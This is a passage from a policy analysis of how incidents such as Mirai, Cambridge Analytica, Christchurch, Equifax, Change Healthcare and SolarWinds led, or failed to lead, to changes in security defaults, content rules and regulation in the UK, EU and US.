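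The UK government introduced a bill on 24 November 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, and Parliament passed it in about a year. The Act let ministers set security requirements, which are in the government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023). The regulations took effect on 29 April 2024.

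The government made only a small part of the standard compulsory. Slides from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, match the legal duties to numbered provisions of the standard. Provisions 5.1-1 and 5.1-2 became a ban on universal and easily guessable default passwords. Provision 5.2-1 became a duty to publish a way for people to report security flaws. Manufacturers must also state how long they will provide security updates, but there is no minimum period, so a company can comply by announcing a short one.

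Manufacturers could keep selling devices with shared passwords throughout the voluntary stage, but that stage made the later ones easier. By the time Parliament debated the bill, engineers had agreed on definitions, and companies that followed the standard had working products. Having this fix ready may explain why Parliament needed only a year. The case fits Cairney and Zahariadis's point about preparing solutions early, but not the idea of a brief policy window. Mirai had been out of the headlines for years by 2021, and the bill still passed because officials had kept working on the problem.

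Writing the details into regulations also makes them easier to revise. The UK government amended its regulations from 4 December 2025 with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but without a new Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2392* (2022) describes a similar attempt by statute, a later bill proposing that a device should satisfy SB 327 if it complied with a labelling scheme based on criteria from NIST, the American standards agency.

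The EU's Cyber Resilience Act took longest and covers far more. It applies to both software and hardware, and requires manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. The European Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in November 2023, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*. The Council of the EU adopted it on 10 October 2024.

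The act entered into force two months later, but most of the duties it places on manufacturers apply only from 11 December 2027. The three-year transition gives manufacturers time to redesign products, arrange tests and prepare the documents they need for the CE mark, with which they declare that a product meets EU rules. The password ban follows the same schedule, although it would hardly need three years on its own.

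Buyers will have waited 134 months after Mirai for the protection. That figure is weaker evidence of how quickly Mirai caused the law, because other attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, happened in the six years before the Commission's proposal, and the EU might well have legislated without Mirai. The link is clearest in California, where a supporter named the attack within months.

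Many households will still be using devices with old default settings after the last date in the table. Products placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. A camera bought in November 2027 can stay in use for another decade with its old settings. Zoom gave two days' notice and then changed its defaults on its own servers, but a law that covers only new devices changes the defaults in people's homes only as they replace their equipment.

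### Evidence of compliance and enforcement

The British penalties are severe on paper. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues, according to Cooley's *European Tech Regulation*. The regulator can also recall products.

Compliance was poor at the start. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reported a check by SafeShark, a testing firm, in the week the rules took effect. SafeShark's director called the level of non-compliance "deeply concerning". About a tenth of the products came with compliance information that omitted the required support period. SafeShark earns money from testing, so it had an interest in alarming manufacturers, but anyone can easily verify a missing date. Most of the failures were in paperwork, so they are weak evidence of how many devices still had shared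 passwords. The government's own commissioned study, DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, was done before the deadline and relied on manufacturers' accounts of their own compliance.

There is little sign of enforcement since then. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, the British regulator responsible, publishes lists of its enforcement actions. The lists for October 2025 to March 2026 have headings for construction products and product safety, but none for the security of connected products. The regulator may have settled some cases through advice or warnings that it did not publish. But the lists show no fines under the rules, up to 23 months after they began, and a penalty deters manufacturers less if nobody has seen it used.

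The EU cannot enforce its main duties before December 2027, but its reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. These duties cover older products too, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports. They don't change any default, but they should give authorities a better record of which weaknesses attackers use.

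Manufacturers had little time to study the Commission's guidance. It ran to more than 80 pages and was published on 27 July, 46 days before the reporting deadline, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Many companies may not have known they needed it. In a 2026 survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research, two groups that work on open-source software, 66 percent of software producers were unfamiliar with the act. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), which cites the survey, adds that the share had risen since the year before.

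## Content and data-access rules rewritten after scandals

Compliance with a content rule is much harder to check than a security setting. A laboratory can test whether every camera in a batch has the same password, but before anyone can check whether a social network removes images of self-harm, somebody has to decide which images count. A security setting applies to every account alike without anyone looking at what users post, while a content rule requires a reviewer or a program to judge each item. The same film of a killing can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a crime on another. Any mistake either leaves something harmful online or silences someone who broke no rule. Pornhub avoided part of this problem by checking who was uploading.

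People also disagree about whether content rules work. A platform may remove more posts because it catches more violations or because users post more of them, and the count excludes violations the platform missed. Data-access rules, which control what outside apps can learn about users, resemble both settings and content rules. A company can withhold a piece of information from every app at once, but if it gives some apps access, it must judge each one.

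Companies and governments rewrote rules of both kinds after three scandals.

| Incident became public | Change | Time since then |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 17 March 2018 | Facebook restricts apps' access to data | 18 days |
| | US order against Facebook | 16 months to the settlement, 25 to court approval |
| Christchurch attack, 15 March 2019 | Australian criminal law | 21 days to adoption, 22 to entry into force |
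| | Facebook restricts livestreaming | 2 months |
| | EU one-hour removal rule | 25 months to adoption, 39 until it applied |
| Molly Russell's death, 22 January 2019 | Instagram announces a ban on graphic self-harm images | 16 days |
| | UK Online Safety Act | 57 months to adoption, 78 until the children's duties applied |

### Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook also let the quiz collect information about their friends, who had never seen it. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook had known since 2015 that he had broken its rules (Facebook, 2018), but suspended the consultancy only on 16 March 2018, the day before newspapers published the story. *Facebook Says Millions More Users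 Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (Segarra, 2018) reports that Facebook later raised the number of affected users from the 50 million first reported to as many as 87 million.

A default setting had exposed the friends' data. The FTC alleged that even people who chose the most restrictive sharing settings still shared data with apps their friends used, unless they also found a separate page to opt out.

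In April 2014, four years before the scandal, Facebook had promised to close this route, although existing apps could use it for another year. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, could therefore say that Facebook had taken the most important preventive steps "years ago" (Kopytoff, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg Finally Speaks Out About Cambridge Analytica Crisis*). But the FTC alleged that Facebook kept sharing friends' information with some apps until at least June 2018, which would make his claim only partly true.

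Facebook's new restrictions of 4 April 2018 mostly closed other routes to user data. *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) listed nine changes. Apps could no longer see event guest lists or group members, or ask for a user's religion, politics or relationship status. Facebook also stopped people from searching for a profile by phone number or email address. Strangers had used that search so heavily that most users' public profiles could have been copied. The search also had legitimate uses, and in Bangladesh it accounted for 7 percent of searches.

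Kogan's quiz had not depended on the phone-number search, so the scandal led Facebook to fix weaknesses that had little to do with it, much as the Aurora intrusion hastened HTTPS in Gmail. In *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (2018), Facebook acknowledged that some of its first changes were already under way and that others related to new EU privacy law, and said the week's events had "accelerated our efforts". The lag of only 18 days also suggests that Facebook sped up existing work rather than designing everything from scratch.

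Some apps could still apply for sensitive data, and Facebook had a poor record of judging them. According to the FTC, it had generally not screened developers before giving them access, and it had often based enforcement of its policies on whether it profited from the developer. A review process still leaves Facebook tempted to favor profitable developers, which it would not be if it withheld the data from every app.

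In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere and about 9 percent of its revenue in 2018. The FTC could demand so much because it accused Facebook of breaking an order from 2012. Zoom, which had no earlier order to break, paid nothing. The new order lasts 20 years and became binding when a federal court approved it in April 2020. It requires Facebook to:

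- set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg cannot dismiss on his own;
- have Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers certify every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order, with personal liability for a false statement;
- review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch;
- cut off developers who fail to certify that they follow its policies or to justify their need for data;
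- obtain users' express consent before using facial recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told them.

The last item sets a default in response to a specific complaint. Facebook had left a face-recognition feature on for tens of millions of people while its policy suggested they would have to opt in. Most of the order, like most of Zoom's, governs how the company makes decisions. Two of the five commissioners voted against the order. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the advertising business that gave Facebook a reason to collect so much data.

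### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it to Facebook until 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the original video, it had about 4,000 views, and someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

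People then tried to upload the video again. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, but about 300,000, or a fifth, appeared on the site before they were removed. The 4,000 views were of the original video only.

Facebook's software compared each upload with a digital fingerprint of the original. This catches exact copies, but some users filmed their television screens, and others edited the video to get it past the software. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, reported more than 800 visually distinct versions. Facebook began matching the soundtrack as well. Its software for spotting violence had missed the live broadcast because it had few similar videos to learn from, and a more sensitive version might have flagged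 thousands of video games. Facebook also rejected a broadcast delay, arguing that, with millions of live videos a day, a delay would mainly slow down reports from viewers.

Australia had a criminal law in force 22 days after the attack, although no ready fix existed. The Senate passed the bill at night with minimal debate, and the lower house approved it the next morning, 4 April (Computerworld, 2019). Parliament could move this fast because it ordered a result and left the companies to work out how to achieve it, and an election was also close.

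Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019* covers recordings of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and kidnapping, if the perpetrator or an accomplice made them. A service that recklessly fails to remove such material "expeditiously" commits a crime. An individual can go to prison for up to three years, and a company can be fined up to 10 percent of its annual turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. If the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has sent a notice about a recording, a court must presume that the service was reckless unless the service can point to evidence that it was not.

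Before the vote, the Law Council of Australia's *Livestream laws could have serious unintended consequences, chilling effect on business* (2019) warned against a "knee-jerk reaction" and asked for a parliamentary committee to review the draft. The Council feared that platforms would delete whistleblowers' evidence of atrocities to avoid prosecution, and that fines based on turnover would punish a company for its size rather than the seriousness of its offence.

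Two ministers replied on the day the bill passed, in Mitch Fifield's *Doorstop with Attorney General Christian Porter* (2019). Fifield, the communications minister, called the law "carefully crafted and narrowly defined", pointing out that it covers only footage from perpetrators and their accomplices and protects professional journalists. Porter said Australians did not want to wait 18 months for a law reform review, and he called the Law Council's whistleblower example "ludicrous".

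This answers the objection for a bystander who films a crime, but not for an activist who finds a soldier's own video of a murder and posts it as evidence, because the law's test is who made the recording, not who shared it. The Act includes defences for news, research and campaigns to change the law, but the defendant has to produce evidence for them, and a company facing a fine of a tenth of its turnover may well prefer to delete the video. Haste also affected the public case for the law. Porter spoke of a platform livestreaming mass murder for 72 minutes, but by Facebook's timings the live broadcast lasted 17 minutes, and the recording stayed up afterwards.

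Early results partly supported both sides. ZDNet's *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content* reports the regulator's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that large platforms often removed material within hours, while some small ones took weeks. The regulator concentrated on unmistakable cases such as beheadings, because a viewer often cannot infer intent from a video. This reduced the risk of overreach, but officials chose that restraint, and the wording of the Act did not require it. Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, told the same inquiry that large penalties could push platforms to hide decades of footage from activists and journalists. The review that critics had wanted beforehand had little effect. The Australian Government (2026) wrote in May that so much time had passed that a substantive response to the committee's report was "no longer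 appropriate".

In mid-May 2019, Facebook introduced a "one strike" policy for livestreaming. *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* (Rosen, 2019) describes the policy as a direct result of the Christchurch attack. A user who breaks one of Facebook's most serious rules even once loses access to livestreaming for a set period, such as 30 days. The policy can stop only people whom Facebook has already caught, so an attacker with a clean record could still broadcast. On 15 May, the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary commitment by governments and technology companies to work against terrorist content online. The United States initially stayed out, citing freedom of speech.

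The EU's rule took much longer. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, notes in *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) that the European Commission proposed it on 12 September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack. FRA was among many bodies that criticised the draft, and legislators added safeguards before adopting it in April 2021. Since 7 June 2022, a platform has had one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders it to.

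Authorities hardly used the power at first. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024) dates the first two orders, both from Spain, to April 2023 and counts at least 349 by the end of that year. Germany sent 249 of them after Hamas attacked Israel in October, so a new attack led to more use of the rule than its start date did.

By October 2026 authorities had issued more than 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). They had also sent almost 190,000 referrals, more than 50 for every binding order. A referral asks a platform to check an item against its own terms, and the platform can refuse without penalty. The threat of an order may make platforms more cooperative. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing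 terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall in Germany's orders, from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025, to platforms removing more material after referrals. As of April 2025, platforms had taken content down after 92 percent of orders. That figure measures compliance, not how much the rule reduced the spread of terrorist material or whether the authorities chose the right items.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 officials, platform employees and outside experts, and found a risk that platforms remove lawful posts. Moderation can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right material often receives less scrutiny. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, but the finding is awkward for a policy that politicians often justify by citing the Christchurch attack, in which a far-right gunman murdered Muslims.

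### Teenagers and self-harm

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017. Her death became a national issue on 22 January 2019, when the BBC published an interview in which her father, Ian Russell, said Instagram had helped kill her. He had discovered she was looking at posts about depression and suicide.

Instagram had already banned posts that encouraged self-harm, but it let people show their own injuries because experts thought that talking about them could bring help. On 7 February it announced a ban on all graphic images of self-harm. It would still allow milder ones, such as healed scars, but would keep them out of search results and recommendations. The company warned that enforcement would take time, so the 16 days in the table are the time to the announcement, not to the finished change. Reviewers still had to separate graphic images from milder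 ones, and the same post may comfort one teenager and harm another. In October 2019 Instagram extended the ban to drawings and memes.

The strongest evidence about Molly's case came in September 2022, when a coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Because the inquest examined a single death, its findings cannot establish how often such posts harm other teenagers.

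The British government had been planning internet safety rules since 2017, and Molly's death gave the case for them a recognisable victim. The government published detailed proposals in April 2019 and introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022. Objections on free speech grounds were the main obstacle. Critics attacked duties covering material that was legal but harmful to adults, and ministers dropped those duties in November 2022 while keeping the protections for children. The bill became law on 26 October 2023.

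Ofcom, the communications regulator, then needed almost two years to write and consult on the detailed codes. Since 25 July 2025, services that allow pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use effective age checks to keep it from children. Platforms must also stop their recommendation systems from showing children this material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in December 2025 it fined a pornography company £1 million for inadequate age checks. But adults now have to prove their age to see lawful material, and hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition to repeal the Act. Many people also downloaded software that makes them appear to be in another country, and children can use it too.

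In September 2024, Meta began moving Instagram users under 18 into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, accept messages only from people the user already follows or knows, and silence notifications at night. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. No single incident preceded the change, but dozens of US states had sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users, and seven weeks before the launch the US Senate had voted 91 to 3 for a children's online safety bill.

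Most of these protections work like security defaults, because Instagram can make an account private without judging any post. In April 2025 Meta reported that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Research on defaults would predict this, but users of that age must ask a parent to loosen the settings, so the figure reflects both acceptance and reluctance to ask. Teen Accounts also restrict sensitive content, which does require judging posts. None of the settings protects a child who has given a false age. In September 2025 a former Meta engineer, Arturo Béjar, and several research and campaign groups published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading.

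American lawsuits have pushed the dispute further towards design. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs attack features the companies built themselves, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Families suing over chatbots' harm to minors make a related argument. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal. New Mexico also asked a judge to order changes to Meta's products. Damages alone do not require companies to change their settings, but thousands of similar claims give them a financial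 reason to do so.

### Meta's reversal in 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop many of its content rules. It would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which it had started in December 2016 after an outcry over false stories during the presidential election. Users would write and rate corrections instead. Meta also lifted restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. It would use software to search only for illegal and very serious material, such as terrorism, child abuse and fraud, and would act on other material only after users complained.

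Meta's main reason was that it was removing too many posts by mistake. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. He also argued that fact-checkers had shown political bias in choosing what to check. Zuckerberg called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Critics noted that Trump, who had accused Facebook of censorship and threatened Zuckerberg with prison, was about to become president again.

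Fact-checkers answered that they had rated claims but never removed a post, and that Meta had decided what to do about the ratings. Other critics said that waiting for complaints shifts the work to the people under attack, and that nobody may complain in a group whose members all approve of a post. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, said in April 2025 that the company had made the changes hastily, and called on it to assess their effects on human rights.

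Meta's figures for early 2025 support part of each argument. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter, while bullying and violent material on Facebook became slightly more common. Meta measured both itself, and averages over a few months could miss serious harm to a small group.

Facebook took 33 months after Firesheep to give every user HTTPS by default. Reversing that now would trigger warnings in Chrome and break apps that expect an encrypted connection. To reverse its content rules, Meta had to edit a policy document and adjust its filters. A company also has a constant reason to drop a content rule, because it must pay reviewers and deal with complaints about their decisions every day. Twitter also stopped enforcing its rules on Covid misinformation in November 2022, a month after Elon Musk bought it, and in June 2023 YouTube stopped removing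 false claims of fraud in past US presidential elections.

Technical protections can also disappear if no law requires them, as Instagram's encrypted messages did in 2026. Legal duties limited what Meta could abandon in 2025. Meta said it would keep treating posts that encourage suicide or self-harm as serious violations everywhere. It could withdraw that promise in the United States, but in Britain, from July 2025, it could be fined up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue for failing to keep such posts from children.

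## Large incidents that changed few defaults

Almost every incident described so far led to a new setting or rule, although some of the changes did not last. These cases can explain how reform happens, but they can't show how often, because a list of ten reforms could come from 12 large incidents or from 500.

To find the rate, researchers need to include the incidents that changed nothing. They also need a comparison group, because rules change without incidents too, as Chrome's treatment of unencrypted pages did in 2026. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) makes such a comparison for natural disasters in 85 countries. Under a United Nations agreement, governments had scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. The researchers calculated how much each country's average score changed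 between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, then checked whether scores rose more in countries where disasters in 2007–2011 were more frequent or severe than usual for that country.

Scores did not rise more in those countries. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. About three-quarters of all the countries improved their scores, and those that had been through a quieter period generally improved at least as much as the badly hit ones. Someone who studied only the badly hit countries could easily have credited the disasters with the reforms. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their own averages. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan reported none after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

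Governments scored themselves, and an average of 22 scores can miss an important reform, such as Japan's creation of a new nuclear regulator in 2012. The study covers floods and earthquakes, so it gives no rate for data breaches, but it weakens the assumption that a worse incident brings a stronger response. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Daniel Nohrstedt argues that researchers should look at the politics that follow a disaster.

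This section covers Equifax, Change Healthcare and SolarWinds because they changed few defaults, so they cannot be used to estimate how often incidents change defaults either. They are still useful for testing the five conditions that should make a changed default likely.

### Equifax and the credit freeze

Equifax is one of three large American credit bureaus, companies that record how people repay their debts and sell reports on them to lenders. In September 2017 it disclosed that hackers had stolen personal information, and the number of people affected was later put at 147.9 million. The hackers had used a known software flaw that Equifax had not fixed. With a stolen Social Security number, a thief can apply for a loan in someone else's name. A credit freeze makes this much harder, because the lender cannot see the victim's report and will usually refuse the loan.

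People could already freeze their credit, but they had to request a freeze from each bureau, and 42 states let the bureaus charge most customers for it, usually $10 or less each time. Only 2 to 3 percent of Americans had a freeze when the hack happened, according to an estimate in Quartz's *It will soon be free to freeze (and unfreeze) your US credit*.

Congress made credit freezes free in a banking law that President Trump signed in May 2018, eight months after Equifax disclosed its breach. The FTC (2018) announced in September that the change had taken effect. The breach was clearly the reason, and even Equifax's two competitors believed the provision would not have existed without it, according to a person quoted in WSJ's *Free Credit Freezes Coming for All U.S. Consumers* (2018). But the default stayed the same, and a credit file is still open to lenders unless its subject asks for a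 freeze. Consumer Reports (2018) told Congress in July of that year that freezes were still a hassle to set up and that relatively few people used them.

A bill from Senator Jack Reed would have changed the default by freezing every credit file (Consumer Reports, *Consumers Union Supports Senate bill creating free default security freeze for consumers*, 2018). Credit bureaus would have needed to get a person's consent and verify their identity before releasing their report to a lender or insurer. The bureaus already made the same identity check when people asked to see their own reports.

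Several groups would have lost from a default freeze:

- The bureaus earn money by selling reports, including for "prescreened" offers of credit that nobody has asked for. Reed's bill would have allowed these only for people who opted in.
- Lenders would have lost applicants who gave up when they found that their file was frozen.
- Carmakers and department stores rely on credit that a customer can get on the spot. Wolf Street's *Debt-Slave Industry Frets over Impact of Mass Credit Freezes* reported that they were already worried in 2017, when so many people requested freezes that the bureaus' websites slowed down or crashed. Lifting a freeze could take up to three business days.
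- Some borrowers would have lost too, such as people who needed a loan quickly but could not pass the identity check.

The freeze would have protected consumers, but they had little influence over the bureaus, whose paying customers are mostly lenders. At a hearing in July 2018, Senator Sherrod Brown pointed out that consumers cannot take their business elsewhere when a bureau fails them. Senator Brian Schatz wanted tighter rules for the bureaus but told his colleagues that "we cannot blow up the system" (transcript, Senate Banking Committee, *An Overview of the Credit Bureaus and the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 2018).

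The 2018 law weakened the argument about delay because it requires bureaus to lift a freeze within an hour of an online request. LegiScan's *Consumer Credit Control Act of 2019* (2019) records that Reed tried again with a similar bill in October 2019. The bill went to committee and did not become law.

The federal law overrides state rules on freezes, so states could no longer act instead. Before the vote, the Consumer Federation of America (2018) had warned that this would stop any state from freezing files by default. California's freeze had also applied to employers and insurers, but the federal one does not, according to Public Citizen's *Lazarus Slams Senate Bill for Preempting Stronger State Credit Freeze Laws*. In the same month that free freezes began, California adopted the first of the laws on factory passwords that followed Mirai. After Equifax, Congress had ruled out similar state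 laws on credit freezes in exchange for saving people a small fee.

### Change Healthcare and the health-security rule

Change Healthcare processes payments between American insurers, pharmacies and doctors. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter its network and shut down its systems with ransomware. Pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions, and clinics went unpaid for weeks. The attackers also took data on about 190 million people. In May, Andrew Witty, chief executive of Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the attackers had entered through a remote-access portal without two-factor authentication. He said that all of the group's external systems now had it.

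The same control was missing at Snowflake, but Snowflake could require its customers to use a second factor, while UnitedHealth could require one only on its own systems. Thousands of other hospitals, insurers and clinics choose their own login rules, within limits set by the Security Rule, a regulation under the health-privacy law HIPAA. The rule has long divided its safeguards into "required" and "addressable" ones. An organisation can omit an addressable safeguard if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable and adopts a suitable alternative where one exists.

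In January 2025, the US health department proposed ending this distinction and making two-factor authentication compulsory. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) attributes the proposal to a rise in large breaches between 2018 and 2023. The attack on Change Healthcare came after that period, so it probably strengthened a case that officials were already making.

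The main obstacle has been cost. The department estimated that organisations would spend $9 billion in the first year, according to daily.dev's *2026 HIPAA Security Rule Update*. It received more than 4,700 comments, and Medcurity's *HIPAA Security Rule 2026* describes considerable resistance from the industry. A small clinic might have to replace equipment whose software does not support a second factor. But the estimate covers the whole proposal, which also includes wider encryption, network maps and regular tests for weaknesses, as Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains. Officials combined the second factor with more expensive requirements, so the industry had a much higher total cost to object to. California's legislators avoided this problem after Mirai by narrowing their bill.

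The department had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. Paubox's *HHS pushes final HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027* reports that the department moved the proposal from the "final rule stage" to "long-term actions" in its summer agenda, with a new date of July 2027. Until then, organisations can still treat a second factor as something to consider. If the department meets the new date, the legal lag to adoption will be 41 months. Organisations would then have another 240 days to comply, for a total of about four years.

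Despite the delay, the rule may still go ahead in some form, according to Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026). Officials took 30 months to finish an earlier set of HIPAA changes, from July 2010 to January 2013, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), and the new schedule would also take 30 months. But the same administration proposed and completed the earlier changes, while this proposal came out two weeks before a change of president. Another proposal, from the end of Trump's first term, made no progress during Biden's presidency and resumed only after Trump returned.

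### SolarWinds and the suppliers' promises

In December 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, had unknowingly sent the update to about 18,000 customers. The attackers used the code to break into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

President Biden responded five months later with an executive order on federal cybersecurity. Agencies had 180 days to adopt two-factor authentication and encrypt their data, so the attack did change defaults inside the government. The order also led the White House budget office to tell agencies in September 2022 to obtain a signed statement from each software supplier that it followed secure development practices, according to the legal alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of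 a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). A supplier that refused to sign risked losing its federal customers, so the government was using its buying power much as a gatekeeper would.

Biden went further in January 2025, four days before he left office. His new order included requirements to validate suppliers' statements, according to Baker Tilly. Trump's June 2025 order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), deletes two of its subsections on software suppliers but keeps the work on guidance for secure development. It also keeps a plan to require a security label, by January 2027, on connected consumer products that the government buys.

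The 2022 requirement lasted 40 months. On 23 January 2026 the budget director, Vought (2026), withdrew it as "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He argued that it put paperwork ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware, but each can now decide whether to ask for the statement.

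Vought's criticism of the paperwork had some merit, because a company that does not know it has intruders can sign such a statement in good faith, as SolarWinds might well have done. But he gave no evidence that the statements had failed, and the validation that Biden ordered in 2025 would have partly fixed this weakness. Agencies with few security staff may now ask suppliers for very little. A two-page memo was enough to reverse the policy because Congress had never made the requirement law.

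### Which conditions were missing

| Condition | Equifax | Change Healthcare | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victim | Partly: a huge number of people, but few could trace a loss to the breach | Yes: patients and unpaid clinics | Partly: mostly government agencies and companies |
| One missing control that people could name | Partly: a freeze limits the damage but would not have stopped the hack | Yes: a second factor | No |
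| Ready fix at tolerable cost | Ready, but costly for bureaus and lenders | Ready, but part of a costly package | No |
| One actor able to switch it on | No: three competing bureaus | No: thousands of organisations | Partly: the government, for its own suppliers |
| Legal power or draft rule | Yes: Reed's bill | Yes: the health department's existing powers | Yes: the president's powers over agencies and their purchases |

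None of the three cases met all five conditions, so none refutes the list. All three lacked a fix at tolerable cost. All three met the fifth condition, which suggests that a legal power or a draft bill achieves little when the people who would pay for the change are well organised.

Hindsight can distort these scores too, because once a reform has failed, it is easy to say that its cost was intolerable. The evidence is better where somebody estimated the cost beforehand, as the health department did. Nobody seems to have done so for a default freeze, so the score for Equifax is based on who objected and what they stood to lose. The fourth condition is easier to judge fairly, because the number of organisations that have to act is known before the incident. A single bureau that froze all its files would probably have lost lenders' business to the other two.

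### The Cyber Safety Review Board

SolarWinds meets the second condition least well because it is hard to say which single control would have stopped the attack. Biden's 2021 order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could answer such questions. The board was loosely modelled on the agency that investigates American plane crashes, and its members came from government and the technology industry. The order directed the board to start with SolarWinds, but it never reviewed that attack. It completed reviews of a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, of a hacking group called Lapsus$, and of a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023.

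The Microsoft review had the most visible effect. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the board with this, but he led the drafting of the 2021 order and later sat on the board, so he is not a neutral judge. Microsoft had also already announced a security programme in November 2023. Still, the board had no power to punish Microsoft or even compel it to answer questions.

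On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board had just begun to investigate the Salt Typhoon intrusion into American phone companies. A former member told Axios that the interview notes would remain but that any new members would probably have to start again (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). The public therefore lost the prospect of an independent account of how the intruders got in, and people who want to change the phone companies' defaults have a harder time identifying which protections were missing.

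The board had weaknesses that its supporters also wanted to fix. Members often had to withdraw from a case because of their ties to the companies involved. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, had asked the department to review the board's structure before appointing anyone, because he saw no safeguard against conflicts of interest. During Salt Typhoon, some victims worried that whatever they told CISA, the agency helping them recover, would reach the board. Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He recommends moving the board's staff out of CISA and giving the board a limited power to demand evidence.

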